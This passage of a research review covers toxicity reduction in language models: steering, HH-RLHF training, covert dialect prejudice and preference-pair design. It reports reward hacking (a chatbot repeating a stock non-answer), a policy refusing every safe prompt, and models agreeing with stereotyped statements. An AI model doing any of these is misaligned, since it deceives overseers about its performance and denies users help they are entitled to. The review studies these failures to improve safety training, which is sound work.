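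These figures don't show whether RAD reduced implicit toxicity. The share of non-toxic prompts that only ToxiGen-RoBERTa flagged may have fallen by more than half, from about 35%, or risen eightfold, from under 2%. Both extremes are unlikely, since they require the two classifiers' flags to overlap almost completely or not at all. A rerun of the experiment could answer the question by counting the continuations that ToxiGen-RoBERTa flags and Detoxify does not, before and after steering.

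A large rise in implicit toxicity would be surprising, though, even if the reward didn't detect it at all. The worked example assumed a user who invites abuse, but most continuations of an ordinary prompt are already clean. If 4% are explicitly toxic and 4% implicitly toxic, removing every explicit one raises the implicit share only to 4.2%, because nearly all of the freed probability goes to clean text. RAD probably did reduce implicit toxicity somewhat, but by less than the 48% in the first table, since part of that reduction must come from explicit text. RAD also involves no training, so the experiment can't show what a policy would learn over thousands of updates against the same scorer.

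### Steering away from explicit comments

Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested a different steering method, DExperts, on prompts meant to draw out implicit hate. DExperts combines three language models. The base model writes the text, an "expert" has learned from non-toxic comments, and an "anti-expert" has learned from toxic ones. The probability of the next token $t$ is

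$$P(t) \propto P_{\text{base}}(t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{expert}}(t)}{P_{\text{anti}}(t)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. The ratio plays the part of a reward. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value in this study, a token that the anti-expert considers four times as likely as the expert does has its weight divided by eight. A token that both consider equally likely keeps its weight. The expert and anti-expert both learned from Jigsaw comments, and the toxic ones were mostly explicit. They would probably disagree sharply about "idiots" and much less about any single word in "don't hire a Dorvan".

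The base model was the smallest GPT-2, and Perspective scored its continuations for toxicity. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, 4.2% of continuations scored 0.5 or more without DExperts, and none did with it. On prompts from ToxiGen, 1.5% still scored that high with DExperts. Each prompt had only one continuation, so these rates are not comparable with toxicity probabilities based on 25 continuations per prompt.

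Surana and colleagues interpret the 1.5% as a robustness gap between explicit and implicit toxicity. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, partly because they did not run the untreated model on the ToxiGen prompts. If 10% of its continuations would have been toxic, DExperts removed most of the toxicity, but if only 2% would have been, it removed very little. The ToxiGen continuations could also be up to 30 tokens long instead of 20, which gave the model more opportunity to write something toxic.

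Using Perspective as the judge may have had the opposite effect. The paper acknowledges that Perspective can struggle with implicit hate, so it may have missed continuations that a person would have found hateful. Perspective caught all the failures the paper describes, which include stereotypes presented as facts, coded language, and compliments that imply something negative about a group, but subtler failures might have scored below 0.5.

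They also found that generation took 3.2 seconds on the ToxiGen prompts instead of 2.0, and suggest that DExperts needs more processing for difficult cases. A simpler explanation is the higher token limit, since generating 50% more tokens would take about 3.0 seconds.

### What models learn from HH-RLHF

RAD and DExperts steer a model while it generates text. Two studies instead trained models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences, which are closer to the data developers use. Neither study varied the form of toxicity, but both examined the responses that annotators preferred.

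Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the chosen conversations in the harmlessness part of the dataset. Only 12% were acceptable by their standard, meaning the assistant declined to engage or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, the assistant was harmless only because it gave no useful answer, for example because it misunderstood the question. The other 44% were harmful, and annotators had apparently chosen them because the alternative was worse.

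One annotator labelled each conversation, and when the team labelled 400 of them again, agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.50). For example, two annotators disagreed about whether a response was harmful or acceptable when the assistant said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to think more carefully and be less confrontational.

The team then used DPO to train three models on different versions of the data: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version. The filter removed conversations whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", to test whether models learn to associate group names with harm. It did not separate explicit from implicit toxicity. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large, with toxicity as scored by ToxiGen-RoBERTa and refusals on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts.

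| Training data | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Full dataset | 0.19 | 0.07 | 61% | 34% |
| Filtered dataset | 0.26 | 0.04 | 49% | 23% |

Toxicity on toxic prompts was much lower with the full dataset than with helpfulness data alone. The difference was smaller for the other two models, Pythia 2.8B (0.44 against 0.62) and OPT 2.7B (0.47 against 0.57). This is some evidence that mixed safety data can reduce the toxicity detected by a judge tuned to implicit toxicity. The team used no judge tuned to explicit toxicity, so the results can't show whether explicit or implicit toxicity fell more.

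Some of the reduction in toxicity may also come from non-answers. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2 Large's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on helpfulness data. Many of the apologies resembled "I'm sorry, I don't understand", which the chosen responses would teach a model to write. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset replied that it did not understand the question.

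Group names strongly affected refusals. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts mentioning African Americans, but only 30% of those mentioning young people. The filter lowered the refusal rate for almost all the identity terms tested, although it removed only about 4% of the training conversations. Chehbouni and colleagues had expected the filtered data to make models more toxic on toxic prompts and less toxic on the others. This happened with GPT-2 Large, but the other two models showed no significant difference.

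Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got a less favourable result with the same data source. They trained three Pythia models and Llama-7B on about 100,000 HH-RLHF comparisons, first by imitating the chosen responses and then with PPO or DPO. The net change in toxicity, as measured by Perspective, was negligible.

They traced this to the data. Perspective scored 5.7% of the chosen responses above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. Imitating the chosen responses made the models slightly more toxic, and the preference training that followed roughly reversed the increase. Since Perspective recognises explicit toxicity more reliably than implicit toxicity, more than 5.7% of the chosen responses probably contain some form of toxicity.

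The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because they used different baselines. Chehbouni and colleagues compared models trained on the full dataset with models trained only to be helpful, while Li and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones. If training for helpfulness makes a model more willing to continue a toxic prompt, safety data could cancel that effect without making the model less toxic than it was before training. The studies also used different judges and training settings.

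Li and colleagues found a much larger change when they asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about demographic groups. Agreement rose from less than 40% before training to more than 80% afterwards, and most of the increase came during the imitation stage. A model that answers "yes" when a user asks whether Dorvans are lazy endorses the insult without using an offensive word, so its answer would probably get a low toxicity score.

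The researchers suspect that the helpfulness data made the models more inclined to agree with users, so the result doesn't show that the training taught them contempt. Another result supports a simple version of this explanation. When the researchers asked the models whether various wrong actions were morally wrong, the share of incorrect "no" answers fell from 57% to about 40%. Both this drop and the earlier change would follow if training made the models say "yes" more often, regardless of the question. The harm to a user who asks about Dorvans is the same whatever the cause, but if this is the cause, adding implicitly toxic examples to the rejected responses might not fix it.

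### Training on implicit examples

There is even less evidence about what models write after training on implicit toxicity. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) shows that a reward can make a model's output more implicitly toxic, but that reward was designed to have this effect. A safety reward would have it only by accident.

*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) is closer to what a safety developer would want. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to detoxify its own text, using 20,000 prompts from ToxiGen. The model then became better at recognising implicit hate in tweets from *Latent Hatred*, a dataset it had not trained on. This suggests that what a model learns from implicit examples can carry over to a new source of text, but the result concerns detection, and a model that recognises implicit hate may still generate it.

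No experiment here compares this kind of training with training on an equal amount of explicit data, or shows whether a reward model trained only on implicit examples would stop a model from writing open insults. A reward model trained on few insults might not penalise them reliably.

### How good the evidence is for each form

There is good evidence that training or steering small models against mostly explicit examples reduces their explicit toxicity. It did so in many models and with several methods, according to both Perspective and Detoxify, and the reductions were often above 70%. The main doubt is whether this would hold for a modern chatbot, which starts out far less abusive than GPT-2 and writes much longer replies.

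The evidence on implied remarks is weak because it rests mainly on ToxiGen-RoBERTa's scores for a few small models, and those scores mix implied remarks with open insults. Explicit training data probably help somewhat, but there is fairly strong reason to think the benefit is smaller than for explicit toxicity. The results don't show how much implicit data would add.

These experiments provide almost no evidence about hostile irony specifically, because none of them counts ironic outputs separately. The closest observation is that some of DExperts' failures were compliments with a negative implication. A continuation of 20 or 30 tokens also gives a judge little of the context that irony depends on.

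Loaded framing has the least evidence. The building-site sentence would probably pass every judge in these experiments. To measure loaded framing, researchers would have to give the model a full set of facts and check which ones it left out, and none of these experiments does that. Any of the toxicity scores above could therefore fall without any change in how fairly the model describes people.

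## Whether training against open abuse leaves covert prejudice

A language model can treat people unfairly without writing anything toxic. Suppose a model calls Dorvans hard-working whenever a user asks about them, but recommends lower-paid jobs to applicants who write in a Dorvan dialect. Each reply looks harmless, so a toxicity score would miss the problem. Researchers call this *covert* prejudice, as opposed to the *overt* prejudice a model expresses when a prompt names the group. Unlike implicit toxicity, which is a property of a single text, covert prejudice appears only when someone compares a model's answers to different prompts.

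Several papers argue that safety training removes overt prejudice but leaves covert prejudice in place or strengthens it. If so, a developer who trains only against open abuse could end up with a model that looks fair but is still covertly prejudiced. The evidence that covert prejudice survives safety training is fairly good, but the evidence that safety training strengthens it is much weaker. None of the papers compares training on explicit examples with training on implicit ones.

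### The same content in two dialects

The claim draws heavily on *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), which introduced *matched-guise probing*. The method adapts an experiment from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers they hear in two dialects. The researchers show a language model a tweet in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") or a version in Standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up"). Without mentioning race in the prompt, they ask what the writer is like and record the probability the model assigns to adjectives such as "lazy" or "brilliant".

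For a trait $t$ and $n$ pairs of tweets, where $x_i$ is the African American English version and $y_i$ the standard one, the score is

$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(t \mid x_i)}{p(t \mid y_i)}.$$

A score of 0 means the dialect makes no difference on average. A score of 0.35 means the trait is typically about 42% more likely after African American English.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its five strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "ambitious", but its five strongest associations with African American English were all negative, including "suspicious" and "ignorant". The models also judged hypothetical defendants from a single text, and convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in the standard dialect.

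Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of training on human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while that of covert associations barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The strength of covert stereotypes rose from 0.15 to 0.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's discussion nevertheless links human feedback to stronger covert prejudice, a stronger claim than these results support. The two models may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

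Dialect signals social standing as well as race. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested models on housing decisions and found that they favoured Nigerian Standard English over the American standard when formally assessing tenants, but penalised it when the questions involved closer social contact. Testing a model with only one kind of question can therefore give a misleading picture of how it treats a group.

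### "Black" as a race and as a colour

The strongest evidence that alignment makes covert prejudice worse comes from Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*. They compared the base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B. Both versions had the same pretraining (the initial training on a huge body of text), but only the aligned one went through Meta's later training, so the comparison is cleaner than the one between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

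In the explicit task, the model says how far it agrees with a statement, such as one that black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". In the implicit task, the model gets the two objects and must write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Other prompts replace the objects with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or with words for innocence and guilt. An unbiased model should never agree with the explicit statements, and should match "black" with the negative word in half of the implicit prompts.

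Alignment reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model made the stereotyped match only 38.5% of the time, less often than chance. With the original words and an instruction to treat them purely as colours, the rate was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model no longer represents an ambiguous "black" as a race, so its safeguards against racial prejudice aren't triggered. They tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its internal representation of "black" or "white" into a question about whether a word refers to race or colour. Their score was the resulting shift towards "color" minus the shift towards "race". The aligned model scored 0.19 on both the ordinary prompts and those that specified colours,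 and −0.35 on the names. The base model scored about −0.02 on the ordinary prompts, so it favoured neither meaning.

Making the aligned 8B model more likely to read the two words as racial also reduced its implicit bias. Replacing its representations of the words with ones taken from a phrase about race cut the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%, and fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial cut it to about 42%. This supports the idea that recognising race helps the model avoid the stereotype. But the example answers also described unequal treatment of Black and white people, so the fine-tuning may have taught the model about discrimination as well as the meaning of the words. Before this fine-tuning, the aligned 8B model still agreed with 61.1% of the explicit statements, so it doesn't show the clean split between explicit and implicit bias found in the 70B model.

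More seriously, the 91.4% may not measure racial prejudice. English has many phrases in which black stands for something bad, such as "black mood" and "blacklist", and a model that treats the words as colours may just reproduce that symbolism. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging harm to a reader, but meeting it doesn't show that the model has become more prejudiced against Black people. The names test this better, and on them the aligned model showed a slight bias in the opposite direction.

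The rise from 64.1% may also reflect better instruction-following. A base model that often misunderstands the task will answer some questions almost at random, which pulls its score towards 50%. If alignment only makes the model answer more consistently, an existing tendency to match "black" with bad words will look stronger.

### Changing the preference data

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained their own models, which let them vary the method and the data. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF in three ways: with DPO, with ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation, a related method without a reference model), and with RLOO and a separate reward model.

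The table gives average matched-guise scores for unfavourable and favourable traits. Positive numbers mean a stronger link with African American English. The fourth column subtracts the favourable score from the unfavourable one to show whether the model links the dialect more strongly with unfavourable traits. The last column gives the same difference for prompts that name the racial group.

| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference, dialect only | Difference, race named |
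|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| After DPO | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| After ORPO | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| After RLOO | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Meta's aligned version | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

All three methods strengthened the link between the dialect and unfavourable traits. Meta's much longer training weakened that link, but it weakened the link with favourable traits even more, so the difference between the two still grew slightly. On these figures, safety training did not reduce covert prejudice and may have increased it a little. Only ORPO clearly produced the expected fall in overt prejudice. But the overt scores are based on only eight words for racial groups, and Barnhart and colleagues warn that these scores vary a lot.

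The training may also have been too weak to show what a reward can do. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, and RLOO raised the average score from the reward model ArmoRM only from 0.062 to 0.064. ORPO did not raise it at all, while Meta's aligned version scored 0.095. If a method barely makes a model's replies safer as measured by the reward model, its failure to remove covert prejudice is weak evidence about the effect of the training data.

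The team then repeated the DPO training with other preference data, the closest this research comes to testing whether the choice of examples matters. They used PKU-SafeRLHF; 200,000 comparisons from the general-purpose preference data for the open model OLMo; and a version of HH-RLHF that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English, both alone and mixed with the original. The overall pattern of covert associations changed little. In nearly every version, the model linked African American English with less prestigious jobs when the tweets in the two dialects differed in content.

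Training only on the translated data raised the average score across all traits by 0.16 for tweets with matched content and 0.26 for the others. The model linked the dialect more strongly with traits in general, both good and bad, so the increase doesn't show that it became fairer. The datasets also differ in source, subject and size, and none of the runs compared insults with implied contempt.

### Where stereotypes reappear

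Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who all work at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, ran a much broader test in *Redirected, Not Removed*. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering nine kinds of bias: gender, caste, race, religion, class, health, accent, party politics and country. The prompts used seven types of task, ranging from openly choosing between two people to filling in a blank. In one fill-in-the-blank prompt, the model had to say whether a person "considered pure and sacred" was a Brahmin, from the top of the Hindu caste hierarchy, or belonged to one of several lower-status groups.

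Kumar and colleagues argue that aligned models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks but reproduce them on implicit ones. The *stereotype score* is the share of answered prompts in which the model gave the stereotyped answer. Their average scores don't consistently show this difference between explicit and implicit tasks.

| Model | Explicit tasks | Implicit tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
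| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok-4.1, without reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4.1, with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Four of the seven models gave stereotyped answers more often on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones, but the rates varied more between individual tasks than between these two groups. When models agreed to choose between two people, the most explicit task, they made the stereotyped choice at least 91% of the time. When filling in blanks, they did so about 99% of the time. But on an implicit task, where they chose one of three ways to continue a story about a member of some group, most models picked the stereotyped option less often than the one in three expected by chance.

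Some tasks also call for stereotypes almost directly. In one, the model must assign two people to jobs "based on common societal perceptions". A model can answer correctly by reporting what other people believe, so a high score doesn't establish that it would treat the two people differently. Kumar and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't show what alignment changed.

Kumar and colleagues' results on refusals are more useful for choosing data. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 8.7% of prompts that attached a negative description to a caste, but only 1.0% of those with a positive description. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. They suspect that training penalises insults to low-status groups but not praise reserved for high-status ones, though they didn't examine the training data. A reward model trained only on insults would be unlikely to penalise "Hire someone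 from an old local family, they know how to work", which doesn't mention Dorvans but may keep one of them from getting a job.

Refusals also depend on how a prompt conveys the user's identity. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two open models on prompts in which the user either stated an identity or wrote in a dialect. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, while writing in dialect reduced them to almost none. This is consistent with safety training that teaches models to react to explicit identity words. Refusal rates measure only willingness to answer, though, and a model can answer a user more readily while still being biased against that user.

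Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three aligned models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English worse, and the gap grew when the prompt named the dialect, so naming the group does not always make a model more careful. The gap also grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. Comparing two responses in one prompt could therefore increase a reward model's bias too.

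### What pretraining contributes

The simplest explanation for covert prejudice is that models learn it from pretraining text. Hofmann and colleagues point out that web pages contain mockery of African American English as well as open racism. Developers filter out much of the open racism and then train against what remains, but few look for prejudice triggered by dialect. On this account, safety training leaves the covert associations in place rather than creating them.

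Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found some evidence in *Explicit vs. Implicit* that training against open abuse leaves covert prejudice. They trained two small Llama 3.2 models with DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and measured bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias, meaning agreement with stereotyped statements, fell to near zero in the larger model. Implicit bias, measured by having the models match names and other words to attributes, stayed roughly level. Among base models, implicit bias rose with size, reaching 0.72 in the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, where explicit bias was only 0.03. The gap between the two can therefore exist before any safety training.

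The race results are less clear. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the model chooses from five typically white and five typically Black names, and its answer counts as a stereotype only if it pairs a white name with the good word and a Black name with the bad one. A model that always chose one name from each group but assigned them at random would score 0.50. All six aligned models tested scored lower than that on race, from 0.27 to 0.46. The strongest stereotypes were about men's and women's jobs, with scores from 0.73 to 1.00.

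If pretraining supplies the associations, a developer can't conclude that explicit training examples caused them, or that implicit examples would remove them. Training a reward model on implicitly toxic remarks about Dorvans teaches it to score such remarks lower, but this may not teach the policy to give a Dorvan applicant the same advice as anyone else, because none of the unequal replies is toxic on its own.

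More direct training can change some covert associations. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings as its standard version. This reduced bias on five traits, including intelligence and politeness, when the model was given one tweet at a time, but the gains did not hold consistently when it was given both versions together. The training data contained matched pairs and no explicitly or implicitly toxic examples, so the improvement came from teaching the model to treat speakers of the two dialects alike, which a reward for harmless text does not require.

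## Combining forms and building better training pairs

Matched pairs could also teach a reward model about toxicity itself. If two responses differ only in whether they express contempt, the model can't rank them based on the presence of an insult, a group's name or an apology. Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for building such pairs, so the one below combines findings about separate steps and fills the gaps with inference.

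### A procedure for building the pairs

1. Keep a large set of explicitly toxic responses, each paired with a clean one.
2. Add rejected responses that contain implied remarks, hostile irony and loaded framing. Give each a clean partner that answers the same prompt, mentions the same group, and has about the same length and tone.
3. Add clean responses that look toxic on the surface, such as counter-speech (replies that challenge prejudice), quotations of abuse, friendly irony, and factual reports that reflect badly on someone.
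4. Read every chosen response. A sly remark must not win just because the alternative was an open insult.
5. Before training, check how easily a simple classifier can pick out the chosen responses.

Explicit examples are useful because a scorer trained mostly on insinuation may not reliably recognise open abuse. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser (2024) tested ToxiGen HateBERT, a detector specialised in implicit toxicity. Its F1 was 0.88 on ToxiGen's statements but 0.82 on Jigsaw's mostly explicit comments, where Perspective scored 0.92. Each detector did best on data like its own training data, which is a reason to train on both explicit and implicit examples.

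Existing datasets offer little help with the second step. *CausalDetox* (2026) notes that Jigsaw's comments, ToxiGen and *Latent Hatred* lack pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with the same meaning, and introduces ParaTox, a benchmark of such pairs. Paraphrasing suits explicit abuse, since a writer can delete "idiot" from a complaint about a late delivery and keep the complaint. An implicitly toxic remark often has no non-toxic paraphrase, because the contempt is its meaning. In that case, the non-toxic sentence in the pair has to make a different point about the same group.

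*ToxiGen* (2022) uses looser matching, with equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about each group. This stops a group's name from predicting the label across the dataset, but the toxic and benign statements can still differ in other ways.

Here are two closely matched pairs about the Dorvans.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a one-sentence summary of some notes. The notes say that a building site is three weeks behind because cement arrived late, and that inspectors came during the lunch hour. | "Inspectors found Dorvan workers at lunch on a site delayed by late cement." | "Inspectors found Dorvan workers sitting down on a site delayed by three weeks." |
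| A user asks how to answer a neighbour who calls Dorvans lazy idiots. | "You could say that 'lazy idiots' is unfair, and ask which Dorvans he has worked with." | "You could say that 'lazy idiots' is unfair, and that Dorvans try hard at simple tasks." |

In the first pair, both summaries are true, name the group and are 13 words long. The prompt includes the facts that the rejected summary leaves out, so the scorer has the information to detect the omission. In the second pair, both responses quote the insult and disagree with it, so penalising the phrase "lazy idiots" doesn't distinguish them. To rank them correctly, the scorer has to detect that the rejected response replaces the insult with a more polite one.

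A few such pairs would create new shortcuts. From the first pair, a scorer could learn to reward any mention of lunch, or to penalise any unflattering sentence about Dorvans. The developer therefore needs notes in which a Dorvan crew did abandon the site, with an accurate summary as the chosen response and an evasive one as the rejected. For irony, the developer can use "What a work ethic" as the chosen reply to a user who cheerfully admits to sleeping until noon, and as the rejected reply to a question about Dorvan builders.

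Leaving look-alikes out of the training data can do a lot of damage, as OpenAI found with refusals. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model trained on annotators' rankings of responses to safe and unsafe prompts. Only a third of the safe prompts came with a low-ranked refusal, so the data contained three times as many good examples of refusing as bad ones. The reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, and the policy trained against it refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team corrected much of the problem by including a refusal among the lower-ranked responses to every safe prompt. By analogy, if quoted insults appear only in rejected responses, a reward model may learn to penalise any response that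 quotes one.

Matched pairs also make labelling errors more harmful. Muhamad and Sari warn that focusing on borderline pairs can amplify annotation noise and the effect of identity terms that correlate with the labels. Annotators disagree most about subtle cases, so it makes sense to have several people read each implicit pair and to drop the pairs whose meaning they can't agree on.

### Why it matters who wrote each side

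A developer might have a strong model write the clean responses, and take the toxic ones from the policy or from social media. In either case, the clean and toxic responses have different authors, and the scorer can learn to recognise the author.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a problem of this kind in safety training. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and varying only the source of the responses. They then tried to get harmful answers from each model with 100 test prompts. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for three of the models.

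| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own best | Policy's own worst | 16% | 1% | 29% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 26% | 3% | 40% |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from the same eleven | 30% | 4% | 39% |
| GPT-4o's | Policy's own | 56% | 30% | 66% |
| A larger model's | Policy's own | 50% | 33% | 68% |
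| Original dataset's chosen response | Policy's own | 64% | 31% | 68% |

In the first three rows, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. Pairs written entirely by the policy gave the safest result for all six models. The source of the responses barely affected scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned superficial differences in style. Models were safest when the classifier could separate the responses moderately well, and less safe when it could barely separate them, perhaps because nearly indistinguishable pairs carry too weak a signal or contradictory labels.

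Style may not explain the whole gap. In the last three rows, nobody checked that the policy's own response was less safe than the one it was paired with, so some pairs may have contained no useful safety signal. The second and third rows also mix authors, but a reward model ranked the responses, and their results are much closer to the first row's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing the responses, and a smaller part from having a single author.

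The stylistic cues that revealed a response's author were also hard to remove. Wang and colleagues tried to repair one set of mixed pairs by matching average length, cleaning up the formatting, or keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. The attack success rate went from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53% respectively. Matching on length and tone, as in the procedure above, may therefore leave other traces of the author.

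These experiments used DPO and measured compliance with harmful requests, so applying them to a reward model for contempt is an inference. If it holds, a developer should have the same model, preferably the policy or a closely related model, write both sides of each implicit pair. The model could draft a clean reply and then rewrite one clause to add contempt. It should also rewrite a clause of the clean version without adding contempt, or the reward model might learn to detect editing. A model with strong safety training may refuse to write the contemptuous version or may exaggerate the contempt. If so, one less restricted model could write both versions.

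NVIDIA's recipe for *Nemotron 3 Nano* carries less of this risk than the GPT-4o pairs, although the two responses in most of its pairs probably come from different models. The same five models generate both the chosen and the rejected responses, so which model wrote a response predicts its label only if some models contribute more to one side. That could still happen, because models that are easy to jailbreak will generate more of the harmful responses.

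### One score, several scores or a written policy

The simplest reward model gives a single score for all forms of toxicity. It needs only one set of labels, but when the score rises, the developer can't tell whether implied contempt fell along with open abuse. A model could instead give separate probabilities for explicit abuse, implied remarks, hostile irony and loaded framing. That requires labels for each form, and the developer still has to combine the probabilities into one reward.

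How the four probabilities are combined makes a large difference. Suppose a response scores 2%, 90%, 4% and 4%. The average is 25%, which hides the 90% probability of an implied remark, while the maximum is 90%. But taking the maximum also flags more clean responses by mistake. If each score wrongly flags 5% of clean responses and the errors are independent, at least one of the four will flag 18.5% of them.

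Villate-Castillo and colleagues combined existing detectors instead of training a new scorer. Perspective detected explicit toxicity and ToxiGen HateBERT detected implicit toxicity. If their combined result was "not toxic", a third detector, ToxDialogDefender, classified the response together with the conversation before it. The reward was −1 for a toxic response and +1 for any other. The team didn't use separate reward values for explicit and implicit toxicity because it thought they might mislead the policy.

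Combining Perspective with ToxiGen HateBERT improved detection. Perspective's F1 on ToxiGen was only 0.58. On a test set drawn from both Jigsaw and ToxiGen, Perspective scored 0.75, ToxiGen HateBERT 0.85, and the two together about 0.88. On data from another source, the combination scored about 0.87, while the separate detectors scored 0.83 and 0.80.

The formula for combining them leans heavily towards explicit toxicity, however:

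$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = -0.99 + 5.46\,s + 1.09\,t - 2.08\,n.$$

Here $P$ is the combined probability that the text is toxic, $s$ is Perspective's score, and $t$ and $n$ are ToxiGen HateBERT's outputs for "toxic" and "not toxic". If $t$ and $n$ are probabilities that add up to 1, a Perspective score of 0.57 is enough to flag a text even when $t$ is 0. When Perspective's score is 0, $t$ has to reach about 0.97 before the formula flags the text. A subtly toxic remark with no rude words could easily score lower than that, so ToxDialogDefender would have to catch it.

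The team used this reward and PPO to train BlenderBot, a 90-million-parameter chatbot, on comments from the forum 4chan that tended to provoke toxic replies. The share of toxic replies fell from 23.9% to 4.9% in the best of three runs, and to 5.9% and 10.9% in the others. Automatic measures of coherence and grammar did not fall. But the toxicity figures seem to come from the same detectors that supplied the reward, and they aren't broken down by form. The team also didn't train a model on Perspective alone, so it's unclear what the implicit detector added.

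With longer training, the chatbot gamed its reward in a familiar way. After 10 to 20 of the 100 epochs (rounds of training), it paid less attention to what users wrote and began to repeat a stock reply, saying it wasn't sure what they were talking about and asking what they meant. This reply can follow almost any comment and is never toxic.

Mu and colleagues used a fourth design, in which a language model judges each response against a written policy. They split the policy into yes-or-no statements, such as whether the response refuses or uses judgemental language. The judge estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

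$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

The team fitted the weights $w_i$ to about 27,000 synthetic responses ranked according to the policy. There are so few weights that fitting them takes only minutes on a laptop. The method also needed 518 human-labelled responses, which the team used to refine the judge's instructions.

Human evaluators compared three policies, and the one trained with the written rules best balanced safety with answering safe prompts. It answered 97% of the safe prompts, and 97% of its responses were safe. All responses from the policy trained on human safety data were safe, but it answered only 85% of the safe prompts. The policy trained for helpfulness alone answered 98% of the safe prompts, but 94% of its responses were safe.

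For toxicity, a developer could write statements such as "the response attributes a bad trait to a group", "the response quotes an insult in order to reject it", and "the response omits a fact from the prompt that would excuse the people it describes". The last statement would catch the building-site summary even with no examples of loaded framing in the training data. A developer who finds a new kind of sly remark can add a statement for it instead of relabelling a dataset.

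The design depends on the judge's accuracy on such statements, which in Mu and colleagues' tests rose from 44% for the smallest judge to 94% for the largest. They caution that rules suit behaviour that people can divide into easily judged statements, and irony may not divide that way. A judge that can't recognise a sarcastic compliment will miss it even if the policy clearly forbids sarcasm. A trained scorer and a written policy therefore probably work better together, and the matched pairs can also be used to test the judge.

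NVIDIA's reward model falls between the two designs because it reasons before it scores but learns its standards from preference data. NVIDIA cites several studies in which such models generalised better than ordinary pairwise scorers.

### Repairing a trained reward model

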